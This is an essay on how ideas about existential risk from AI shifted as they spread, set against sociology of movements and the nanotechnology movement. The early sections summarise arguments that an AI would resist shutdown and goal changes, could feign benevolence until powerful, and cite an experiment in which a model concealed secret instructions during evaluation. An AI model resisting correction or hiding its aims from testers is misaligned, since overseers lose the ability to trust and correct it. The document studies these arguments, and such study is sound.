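# How ideas about AI risk changed as they spread from mailing lists to companies and governments

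## The ideas, their first holders, and what counts as a change

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The case for taking it seriously took shape between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, among a few people on internet mailing lists and at two small institutes. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, signed a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Philanthropists and universities had taken up the subject by then, and governments soon followed. As the case spread, its vocabulary and parts of its reasoning changed. The natural baseline for judging these changes is the argument as its first holders made it.

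### The original argument

The argument begins with the possibility that AI will come to exceed human intelligence, perhaps quickly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the reason to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the case from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) admitted that its speed was hard to estimate, since each improvement helps an AI find the next one but the easiest improvements come first. They still expected it to be fast. They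 thought powerful AI depended on an insight in software, and that when someone had that insight, there might already be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the program.

The next idea is that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could be highly intelligent while its only goal was to count grains of sand. Bostrom allowed that a fully rational agent might see what is morally right and act on it, but argued that a machine could still plan superbly while lacking whatever further faculty moral insight requires. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is. Bostrom did think, however,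 that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

A capable agent has reason to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal is, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A machine built to calculate pi cannot continue after someone switches it off, so it has reason to keep running even if it has no instinct for survival. It also has reason to stop people from rewriting its goal, to become more intelligent, and to gather energy, matter and computers. A modest goal does not remove the problem. Bostrom considered an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips, and observed that after making them it could keep checking the count, using more resources each time, as long as it had no better use for them.

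Together, these ideas imply that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, would have both the means and a reason to take what people need to live. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that even without malice, human survival would become unlikely if such an AI found a use for the available energy that served its goals better than supporting human life. A slightly wrong goal could be enough. Human values are complicated and people cannot identify them simply by introspection, so an instruction will probably leave some out, and the AI would have no reason to respect those. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned in the same paper that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, in which case tests on weaker versions would be falsely reassuring.

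Later researchers disputed most of these links. The weakest is probably the step from the range of possible minds to the machine that engineers will actually build. Burden and colleagues relate an analogy from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford. Only one of the possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane has every window shut, yet designers choose that one. If AI improves gradually, developers may likewise notice grasping behaviour in weaker systems and correct it. Burden and colleagues accept that this argument has force but don't think it settles the matter, because a system's skill at hiding its aims could improve suddenly even if everything else improved slowly.

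### First holders and later carriers

Good contributed one part of this argument, and the writer Vernor Vinge contributed another in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race". The people who combined these parts can be called the founding community. They developed the argument on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and on the web forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, hoping to build "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and gave the argument its academic form.

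After them came philanthropists, academics, AI companies, campaigners and governments. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, roughly shows this order. Researchers account for 56 percent of the events up to 2013, though that period has only nine events. Funders account for 24 percent from 2014 to 2019. From 2024 on, researchers account for 29 percent, industry for 26 percent and government for 24 percent. The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly events were collected for each period, so the order of arrival is more reliable than the proportions.

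Many people belonged to more than one of these groups. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path: a student joins a reading group on superintelligence, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads research on the same community's web forums in the evenings. So when a company's language differs from an institute's, the speakers may still have the same training and even the same beliefs.

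### Four kinds of change

Meaning drift occurs when a word stays the same but its meaning changes. In the mid-2000s, "AI safety" referred mainly to keeping a future superintelligence beneficial; by 2025, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the *International AI Safety Report* was also using it to cover disinformation and cyberattacks. Drift is hard to notice because two people can agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it. "Alignment" roughly means getting an AI's goals to match what people intend or value, but Grietzer (2024) listed six separate problems that people call "the alignment problem". A word's connotations can also change. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who said they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

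Definitions are a poor guide to drift in a word's meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that people may define a word one way and apply it another. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers all harms from AI, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Tracing drift therefore requires looking at what people apply the word to. Where they draw a field's boundaries affects who receives funding and whom politicians consult as an expert.

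In other cases, writers kept the idea but changed the word. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008 of AI "drives", which Bostrom renamed instrumental goals because "drive" suggested a psychological urge. His example was that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. Few replacements preserve the original idea so well. The term "transformative AI", which some writers came to prefer to "superintelligence", defines a system by its effects on the world rather than its intelligence, so it covers dangers that the original argument did not.

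People can also accept a conclusion without knowing the argument for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and reported that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The paper's detailed results are inconsistent with the second figure, since they show 37 percent knowing at least a little about the concept. On either figure, at least two in five respondents shared the concern without knowing the step that leads to it in the original argument. Some of them will have had other reasons for concern, since "catastrophic risks" is a wider category than extinction by a superintelligence. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and 43 percent of respondents also thought such risks were overstated.

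A subtler form of the same change is to keep a conclusion but reach it by a different argument. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski found that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment, an assumption that AI would advance in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that catastrophe was likely. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued that misaligned AI could be dangerous even without the jump. Others dropped alignment as well and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. All of them still held that AI deserved priority, but they no longer agreed on why. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one.

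Lastly, a claim can grow stronger or weaker. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly. *The Problem*, a more recent statement from their institute, MIRI, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in, and reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. This forecast leaves room for hope because it is conditional on inaction, but it is still a far stronger claim. The proposed remedy has changed too. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce and preferred to build Friendly AI, whereas MIRI now wants governments to halt development. Claims have also weakened. On Adamczewski's reading, Christiano and Grace left open whether the harms they foresaw would count as "existential risk" at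 all.

### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

These changes have several possible explanations. One is organizational interest, where a body changes its message because the new one helps it raise money, hire, sell or stay within the law, much as sociologists of social movements have long predicted. Another is adaptation to an audience, where speakers keep their beliefs but change their wording so that a minister or an engineer will listen. A third is loss in retelling, which can happen without anyone intending it. Each person passes on a little less than they heard, so fidelity, the amount of an idea's detail that survives, falls. Finally, people may have learned something about AI that gave them reason to think differently.

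Timing helps to separate these explanations. A change that follows an experiment, or the arrival of a new kind of system, may well be learning. If nothing new had been learned about AI, and the change followed a large grant, a wave of hiring, the first paying customers or a new legal duty, then interest or audience is the better guess. Self-interest is a poor explanation, though, for a message that lost an organization money or allies. The speaker's other writings usually show whether part of an argument was trimmed or forgotten, because someone who shortened it for a speech can still produce the long version.

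The idea that AI would advance in a sudden jump seems to have lost support because people learned from evidence. In the 2010 version, the jump would come when a software insight was applied to idle hardware. From 2012 onward, however, neural networks improved in part through massive and fairly continuous increases in computing power, and the research group AI Impacts reviewed the history of technology and found that sudden jumps were rare. Burden and colleagues report both findings and conclude that the case for existential risk holds without this premise, because writers have since described plausible ways for gradual progress to end in catastrophe too. They may be right. But if a conclusion holds up without a premise once used to support it, either it had other support all along or it had adherents who never relied on that premise, and we cannot tell which from the dates.

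The explanations often apply together, as they did for the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which gives no reasons and recommends no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was short because a longer statement can bury the core message and "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that the statement served the interests of the companies that build AI, since it played up the technology's power and committed them to nothing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized an open letter from two months earlier that asked for a six-month pause, but he signed this statement, which asked for no pause. Both accounts fit the facts, since Hendrycks's explains why the drafters wrote so little and Meyer's explains why executives found it easy to sign. Neither commercial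 interest nor loss in retelling does much to explain why the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed. He spoke of the climate warnings that the world had ignored 35 years before.

The causes of MIRI's growing pessimism are just as hard to separate. MIRI cites evidence that did not exist in 2010, such as a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluation. Also in 2024, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy, which gave it a new audience and a new use for a stark message. Comparing MIRI with other people who saw the same evidence helps somewhat. According to Field, prominent AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99 percent, so the evidence alone cannot have determined MIRI's estimate.

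A community's prevailing view can shift because its membership changes, even if no individual changes their mind. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that there were surely people in 2010 who feared the misuse of AI above everything else, and that they may since have become part of the community.

Calling the later versions corruptions presumes that the original was right, and its own makers were less sure of that. Yudkowsky has said that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. Garfinkel supports the growth of the field and thinks work on AI is among the best ways to improve the long-term future. Yet he holds, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that the classic arguments received too little scrutiny, given that they had redirected millions of dollars and many careers. It is also disputed which version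 came first. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reverses the usual history of "AI safety", saying that engineers had worked for decades on making AI systems robust and reliable, and that the concentration on existential risk narrowed this older and broader subject. On that account, a government that uses the term for every kind of harm has restored its meaning, whereas a member of the founding community would say that the government had stretched it.

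## What sociology predicts about growing movements

For more than a century, sociologists have studied what happens to a cause once its supporters have an organization to run. The classic account is the Weber-Michels model, which combines the work of Max Weber and Robert Michels. In this model, movement organizations grow more conservative as they become established, and come to put their own survival before their goals. Later researchers found that this happens only under some conditions, and that movements can also split, merge or grow more radical. Organizational interest therefore shouldn't automatically be the first explanation for any softening of the case about AI risk.

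### Weber: from a founder to an office

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of work that appeared in German two years after his death, Weber (1947) distinguished three reasons why people obey authority. They may accept that rules give someone the right to command, they may follow tradition, or they may trust in one person's exceptional qualities, which he called charisma. Only the followers' opinion of the leader mattered for his purposes, so he applied the term equally to prophets, war heroes and a religious founder who he thought might have been a swindler.

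In its pure form, a charismatic group has almost none of the structure of an ordinary organization. The leader chooses followers personally. They have no salaries, ranks or careers, and usually live on gifts. The group has no general rules, so the leader decides disputes case by case. This arrangement depends on followers' continued belief in the leader, who will probably lose his authority if he fails for long or if they gain nothing.

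Weber thought that charismatic authority "cannot remain stable". He called its change into something that can last, with offices, rules and salaries, "routinization". It starts because the followers want their community to continue. The leader's staff want this even more, and they want it on terms that allow them a family life and a secure place in society. These wishes become urgent when the leader dies or leaves. The group may look for a successor who bears certain signs, as in the choice of a new Dalai Lama, or it may consult an oracle or draw lots. Either way, a rule now determines who leads, and the followers have begun to obey the rule as well as the person.

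The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry distinguishes two main outcomes, a traditional one in which successors inherit the founder's charisma and a rational-legal one. In the rational-legal form, as Weber described it, each official holds an office with set duties, answers to a superior and has training for the job. The organization's money is kept separate from the official's. People must obey the office, but only within its powers.

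Routinization does not require anyone to lose faith. An employee may want the cause to succeed and also want a pension, so sincere statements of belief are poor evidence that routinization has not happened. Better evidence is whether anyone can overrule the founder and what an employee would lose by leaving.

### Michels: from delegates to rulers

Michels applied similar reasoning to a mass party, the German Social Democratic Party, in which he had been active from 1902 to 1907. It was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was also strongly committed to equality, so if a small group ruled even there, the cause was presumably organization itself.

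Michels (1970) argued in *Oligarchy*, a reprint of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, that large workers' organizations have to rely on delegates. A single worker is defenceless against an employer, so workers must organize, but ten thousand members cannot meet and debate every decision. He described how early labour movements tried to keep their delegates under control. Italian farm workers required a league's chief to win four-fifths of the vote, and made their representative carry a mandate signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or had members take turns.

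Such methods work only while anyone can do the job. As the work came to require skill in public speaking, law and administration, unions began to examine candidates, and the German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Michels counted 141 students, 40 of whom had to return to manual labour. He observed that graduates who did so tended to resent the party that had encouraged them to study. The school thus unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members.

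The expert then becomes hard to replace. Members cannot follow the details of administration, so they rely on summary reports. A delegate who has served for some time gains a customary right to the post. The leaders describe their challengers as demagogues, and when they cannot suppress a new current, they put themselves at its head. When young German socialists began to organize, party and union leaders set up a central committee for them, with four seats for the young people and eight for their elders. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Sociologists call this the iron law of oligarchy. In his account, the organization also becomes conservative because it turns from a means into an end. Its leaders owe their position to it, so they avoid anything that might endanger it.

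Michels did not think oligarchy was as inevitable as his slogan suggests. He thought that labour movements also produce people who keep asking why anyone should have authority, and that education makes members better able to supervise their leaders. He compared democracy to a fable in which sons dig for buried treasure and never find it, but improve the soil by digging. Jacobin accepts that large parties have "at least a tendency" to come under the control of their professional staff, which is easier to defend than a law. The German case shows that a commitment to equality is not enough to prevent oligarchy, but it cannot show that oligarchy is unavoidable.

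The two halves of the model also don't necessarily go together, since a few people may control an organization without making it timid. Whether leaders soften the message should depend on who provides the money and members, and what those people want to hear. If supporters want a bolder message, leaders who care only about the organization's survival will give them one.

### Zald and Ash: conservatism as a special case

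Two American sociologists, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (later Roberta Garner), developed this point in a 1966 article on the growth and decay of movement organizations. They argued that, depending on conditions, a movement organization could also vanish, decline, grow, split, merge, become more radical or become more democratic. The article began as Ash's examination answer for a 1963 seminar that Zald helped to teach. Garner and Zald recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012) that the seminar had discussed the limits of the Weber-Michels model at length. *Social Movements*, a 1988 handbook chapter by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, credits the article with undermining the view that oligarchy was inevitable, though Zald co-wrote both works.

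Zald and Ash treated the Weber-Michels pattern as a special case and tried to specify when it applies. They expected variety because a movement organization depends on supporters motivated largely by belief in its goal. Unlike a firm, which can change its product and keep paying its workers, an organization that offers mainly a sense of purpose may lose its people if it abandons that purpose. It also competes with other organizations for supporters, who can usually take their time and money elsewhere.

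According to Proposition 3 in their article, an organization's goals and tactics follow the mood of its potential supporters, and competition for those supporters can push it toward the centre or the extremes. Moderation brings in more members when most potential supporters are moderate, but as they grow impatient, a cautious organization loses them to a bolder one.

After the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the older civil rights organizations became more radical. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose lawyers had argued the case, and the National Urban League were by then more than forty years old, with paid staff and respectable allies. On the Weber-Michels model, they should have become cautious. But the ruling had raised Black Americans' expectations, and newer groups were attracting support with boycotts and sit-ins.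 An older group that kept to lawsuits and negotiation risked losing supporters to them.

Competition between groups may not have been the only cause. McAdam and colleagues describe his argument that Black protest spread in these years partly because political prospects had improved. More Black Americans were voting, they were moving to the Democratic Party, and after the war there was competition for influence among the emerging countries of the Third World. These changes would have encouraged old and new groups alike. The order of events could help separate the explanations. If competition between groups was responsible, an older group should have changed after a rival began to draw away its supporters, and groups without rivals should have changed less.

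According to proposition 8, the Weber-Michels model fits best when a movement has stalled. Zald and Ash meant an established organization whose members no longer expect to win soon. Enthusiasm has faded, but the staff, the building and the regular meetings remain. Sociologists had already studied two relevant organizations before Zald and Ash wrote. The Townsend movement, an American campaign of the 1930s for old-age pensions, fits the description. As the need for it declined, its organizers turned increasingly to social events and selling vitamins. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union was also defeated on its main cause when Prohibition ended in 1933, but it held to total abstinence even though it lost prosperous members as a result. A stalled cause evidently makes the pattern more likely but does not guarantee it.

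Further propositions concern schism, in which a faction leaves an organization and sets up its own. Movements whose ideology leads members to question the basis of authority should split more often (proposition 12), presumably because those members will also doubt their own leaders. Exclusive organizations, which demand long induction, discipline and heavy commitment, should split more often than inclusive ones, which ask little of their members (proposition 13). Someone who disagrees with an inclusive organization can stop attending, but members of an exclusive one have given up too much to ignore a dispute about what it stands for.

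Proposition 14 links schism to Weber's idea of routinization, which makes the core of a movement more conservative and produces splinter groups that are more radical. The people who joined for the founder's original vision are the most likely to object when officials moderate it. If this is right, the largest organizations would soften while the breakaway groups hardened, and a historian who followed only one kind would misjudge how the movement as a whole had changed.

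Propositions of this kind can fit too many outcomes. Proposition 3 is consistent with an organization moving either to the centre or to the extremes. Researchers can test it only if they first establish what potential supporters wanted, without inferring it from what the organization did.

### What later studies found

Researchers have described exceptions to the iron law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied the American printers' union, in which two lasting parties competed for office and incumbents regularly lost. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Voss and Sherman found local unions in California that had returned from bureaucratic routine to radical organizing. This usually happened after a crisis had brought in new leaders, the national union had applied pressure, and staff who had been activists elsewhere had helped. Hiring therefore does not always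 make an organization less radical, and its effect depends largely on where the recruits come from.

In 1973, researchers compared nine of Zald and Ash's propositions with observations and interviews from two campaigns against pornography. Zald and Ash had worked from the literature on large, established national organizations, but their propositions generally held for these small, new ones too. The researchers attributed the exceptions to the leaders' orientation, how specific the goal was, and what members got out of taking part. Two similar campaigns are weak evidence for a general theory, and three extra factors can explain away many failed predictions. Still, the study suggests that in the early history of AI risk, when a handful of people ran one small institute, the character of particular leaders may have mattered more than any general tendency.

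The statistical evidence on schism is better, and it comes from churches. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations year by year. They counted 68 schisms, so the average denomination had a little under a 1 percent chance of one in a given year. They used event-history analysis, which estimates how the yearly rate of an event varies with circumstances, to test 19 possible influences on schism.

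Their explanation was that schisms are a reaction to consolidation. National leaders merge two bodies, create a new central structure or order congregations to follow a common policy, and some congregations resist. Disagreement about doctrine is present in every church, so it cannot by itself explain why a church splits in one year rather than another. Sutton and Chaves counted both mergers and the founding of new denominations as consolidation, because a founding usually subjects existing congregations to a new national body. In their final model, the yearly rate of schism depends on the number of years since the last such event:

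After a founding or merger: rate = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 × ln(years))

After a schism: rate = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 × ln(years))

One year after a consolidation, denominations split at a rate of 0.0021, about five times the rate one year after a split (0.0004). The first rate then fell steeply and the second rose slowly until they met after about 20 years. The difference was no longer statistically significant after about 15 years. Sutton and Chaves suggest that the generation that lived through a consolidation resents it but cannot pass the resentment on.

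Both figures are for a small denomination of 1,000 members. By Sutton and Chaves's coefficients, a denomination with a million members had about 20 times the yearly rate of one with a thousand. Larger churches may contain more varied people or may be harder to control, but they could not tell these explanations apart with their data. Denominations in the liberal National Council of Churches, or its predecessor, had a rate about 70 percent lower than others. Belonging to a conservative federation made no detectable difference, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the lower rate in the liberal council to tolerance of disagreement. This gives some support to proposition 13, since a church that insists on conformity resembles an exclusive organization.

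Many other factors had no detectable effect, including business failures, recent wars, immigration, a recent run of schisms in other denominations and the share of Americans who belonged to Protestant churches. A church's ethnic identity, its formal system of government and whether it had a seminary made no clear difference either.

Two of the null results fit the theory poorly. Changes in the size, bureaucracy and centralization of church head offices are a fairly direct measure of consolidation, but they did not predict schisms. Sutton and Chaves had expected them to, and suspect that irregular reporting obscured the timing of the changes. The effect of mergers also could not be distinguished from that of foundings, and the estimates specific to mergers had the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts. Much of the evidence for consolidation is therefore evidence that newly founded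 denominations are unstable. Newness alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because many of the denominations in the group with low schism rates were also new, having formed in a schism themselves.

Sutton and Chaves argued that schisms cannot be reduced to theological disagreement, but they had no measure of how much the members of a church disagreed. They could show only that the four families of churches did not differ in their rates of schism. Their study therefore does not show that organization matters more than doctrine, though people sometimes read it that way. None of the 68 breakaway groups changed family. Methodists who left a Methodist church, for example, went on calling themselves Methodists. If this is typical, rival factions in other movements may also keep the old name and attach different meanings to it.

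Sutton and Chaves's most persuasive illustration is the split of the Methodist Episcopal Church in the 1840s. Its members had disagreed about slaveholding since the church began in 1784. In 1816 its governing body, the General Conference, adopted a compromise that barred slaveholders from church office if their state's law allowed them to free their slaves. A southern bishop later became a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage. Georgia law did not let him free the people he held, so he had not broken the rule, but in 1844 the General Conference tried to remove him anyway. Southern delegates objected, and by 1846 they had formed a separate church. Sutton and Chaves point out that the split came after sixty years of disagreement, when the General Conference first tried to enforce one side's position.

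That attempt clearly set off the split, but the disagreement had also worsened over the previous sixty years. From the 1830s abolitionists pressed the church to act, and its leaders tried to silence them to preserve unity. Some abolitionists left in the early 1840s and founded the Wesleyan Methodist Church, a more radical splinter of the kind Zald and Ash described. Southerners, who had once asked the church only to tolerate slavery, now wanted its moral approval. Without this worsening conflict, the General Conference would have had little reason to enforce anything.

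The Protestant Episcopal Church avoided a major split over slavery before the Civil War, though it too had members on both sides. Its leaders kept the subject out of the national convention. When a mob wrecked the church of Peter Williams, a Black abolitionist priest, in 1834, his bishop told him to resign his post in the American Anti-Slavery Society. Leaders can apparently stop dissenters from organizing if they already have firm control, but they provoke dissenters when they try to gain more. Sutton and Chaves did not find that centralized church government reduced schism, but their sample left out Episcopalians and Catholics, and they thought including such churches would probably have shown that it does.

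### Does the theory fit forums, institutes and companies?

Sutton and Chaves expected their result to extend to parties, unions and social movements, which all depend on members' voluntary commitment. The groups that spread ideas about AI risk are more varied. LessWrong has readers and writers, MIRI has donors and employees, and OpenAI has staff, investors and customers. None of these groups has a rank and file who elect the leaders, so Michels's argument about how delegates escape the control of voters hardly applies to them.

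Weber's argument applies more easily to companies, because it requires only a founder, a staff and the staff's wish for a secure living. If anything, the pressure to change the message should be greater in a company than in a party. Party leaders must keep members who joined for the cause. A company also has to satisfy investors and customers who may never have heard of the cause, and it can keep employees who doubt its purpose by paying them well. Zald and Ash expected resistance to drift because movement organizations depend on belief, and pay makes an organization less dependent on it.

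Schism also takes a different form in AI than in churches, where whole congregations leave. Sutton and Chaves expected this to be harder where the denomination owns the buildings and controls clergy careers. An AI company owns its computers, data and trained models, but researchers take their skills with them when they leave, so a faction can break away if somebody will pay for new computers. On a web forum, leaving is easy, and a discontented writer can start another site without anyone calling it a schism. Many people in the field also belong to several groups at once, so someone may leave an organization without leaving the movement. A simple count of splits would therefore mean little without knowing who left, what they took with them and whether they kept working with the people they had left.

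A theory designed for ideas rather than memberships may suit this network better. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) combines the sociology of ideas with research on social movements to study organized efforts to change what scholars in a field believe or study. Such a movement has a fairly coherent program that is contentious in the field, and it lasts for a limited time. It is political in that its success would redistribute attention, jobs and money. Because the definition doesn't require a membership list, a forum, an institute and a university laboratory can all belong to the same movement.

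Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to funding, jobs and prestige, and when it has places where its representatives can spend sustained time with potential recruits. Its success also depends on framing its ideas to resonate with the concerns of people already in the field. This last proposition is the most relevant to changes in wording, because it implies that advocates will restate an idea for each new field they enter, even when nobody has paid them to.

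The early history of AI risk fits the first proposition badly, because the founding community had little standing in AI research. A defender of the theory could reply that the mailing lists were only prehistory, and that the intellectual movement began when established academics took up the subject. That may be reasonable, but any movement dated from the arrival of prominent people will have prominent people at its beginning, whether or not the proposition is true.

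The theory also has less evidence behind it than the work on schism. Frickel and Gross drew their propositions from selected cases and offered them as a starting point. By 2014, Frickel told Muehlhauser, other scholars had mostly added to the theory rather than challenged it. He wanted explicitly comparative studies, because a single case study shows little about the wider conditions in which such movements arise. He was still looking for a way to identify these movements systematically across fields and over long periods. Until someone does that, nobody can say how often movements with money, prestigious supporters and good framing have failed.

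Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director when he conducted this interview, and he asked Frickel who might put such research to practical use. Frickel answered that the most obvious market was academics who want to change the direction of their field. He described the theory, in applied terms, as "something like a recipe", though one still under development. On his account, the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. At least one leader of the founding community therefore knew the theory before AI safety became a large field. If the field then grew as the theory describes, this may be partly because people were applying it. The theory could still be true in that case, but the growth of AI safety would be a less independent test of it.

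Zald and Ash are more useful on what happens inside organizations, and Frickel and Gross on how an idea gains a place in a field where it was unwelcome. Neither body of work explains what happens when someone with no stake in an idea reads about it and describes it to a friend. The relevant evidence on that comes from experiments in which people pass a story along a chain, and details tend to disappear on the way.

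### Predictions for AI risk

These theories support seven predictions about how the ideas should have changed as they spread. Each prediction needs a result that would count against it, because almost any history will seem to confirm a theory when read with that theory in mind.

1. Institutes and companies with secure incomes but little prospect of reaching their original goal will soften their claims and devote more effort to keeping themselves going. This is the Weber-Michels model in the conditions where Zald and Ash thought it fits best. It would be wrong if such organizations usually hardened their demands, or gave up money and allies in order to keep them.

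2. Where organizations compete for supporters, their message will move toward what those supporters want, whether that is the centre or the extremes. To test this, one must know the supporters' views from polls, donors' statements or similar evidence. Organizations that moved away from the people they were competing for would count against it, as would equal movement among organizations that had no rivals.

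3. Splits will cluster in the few years after a merger, a major new partnership or a new attempt by leaders to control staff, even if the underlying disagreement is much older. The prediction fails if splits are just as common when nothing about control has changed.

4. Groups that demand heavy commitment and teach their members to question authority will split more often than open groups that ask little. It fails if open groups produce as many organized breakaways, not counting people who merely drift off.

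5. As the leading organizations routinize, their core will become more conservative and the groups that leave will be more radical. If most breakaway groups turned out to be milder than the organizations they left, this would be wrong.

6. An established field will take up the ideas once respected people in it are dissatisfied, money and jobs are available, and advocates have restated the ideas in terms of problems the field already recognizes. The counterexample would be a field whose members accepted the original argument in its original terms before any of this happened.

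7. With each retelling outside the founding community, conclusions will survive better than the premises and qualifications behind them. This should hold even among people who gain nothing from a simpler version. It would be refuted if distant audiences could explain the intermediate steps, such as instrumental convergence, as well as the founding community could. If the steps disappeared only where their absence benefited the speaker, organizational interest would be the better explanation.

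## Three earlier cases: nanotechnology, atomic scientists and environmentalism

Movements concerned with nanotechnology, atomic energy and the environment each warned of grave danger, and governments then took up their subjects. Enough is known about how these movements turned out to test the seven predictions on them. Nanotechnology is the closest comparison because some of its early followers later developed the arguments about AI risk.

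### Nanotechnology: one word for two programmes

In a 1981 paper, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out a plan in which chemists would learn to design proteins as parts for molecular machines, and those machines would build better ones. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the plan to a wide public. The book centred on the "assembler", a molecular device that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler called this nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology*, the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had coined the word in 1974 for processing materials to within about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre.

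Drexler expected assemblers to make goods cheaply and cleanly, repair the human body and open the solar system to settlement. He also warned that self-copying assemblers, like thinking machines, could endanger humanity and all other life. He thought somebody would inevitably build them, so he wanted the United States and its allies to do the research first. The Singularity Institute later reasoned in much the same way about Friendly AI.

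The two movements shared followers as well as arguments. Molecular machines were a regular topic on the Extropians list, and Adam Keiper wrote in *The New Atlantis* that transhumanists and supporters of cryonics cherished Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies, and the institute's history of the subject, *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, mentions molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence together.

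Public attention centred on "grey goo", a scenario in which runaway replicators turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about self-replicating machines in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton published a novel about a predatory swarm in 2002. Drexler later called such scenarios popular fantasies that grew out of "a few quite different statements" in his book *Engines of Creation*, and added that the ideas behind those statements were obsolete within a few years. His first claim understates what the book said. *Engines of Creation* used the phrase "gray goo problem" and warned that tough replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. His second claim is fair, since by 1992 he was describing factories instead of free-roaming replicators.

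While Drexler was writing, physicists learned to see and move single atoms. Two IBM researchers in Zurich invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, and in 1990 two of their colleagues in California reported that they had used one to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. Drexler had little influence on this work. In *Apostolic Succession*, Toumey (2005) found that scientific journals cited the 1981 paper fewer than ten times a year until 2001. He also wrote to leading researchers, and most of those who answered said that Drexler had not influenced them. By then they had reason to distance themselves from him, so the citation counts are the better evidence. But the protein designer Carl Pabo named Drexler as a key source of his motivation, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, said that *Engines of Creation*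 had led him into nanotechnology.

Drexler had more effect in Washington. In 1992 he told a subcommittee led by Senator Al Gore that controlling matter molecule by molecule could become the basis of cleaner manufacturing. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) places him at the front of a wave that eventually brought government money to "more conventional and staid research programs". Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, was the official who did most to obtain that money. In the mid-1990s he set out to rid the subject of exaggerated claims. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Bennett and Sarewitz put its first budget at $270 million and its 2004 budget at $961 million. The National Science Foundation's first programme devoted to the field, in 1991, had cost about $6 million.

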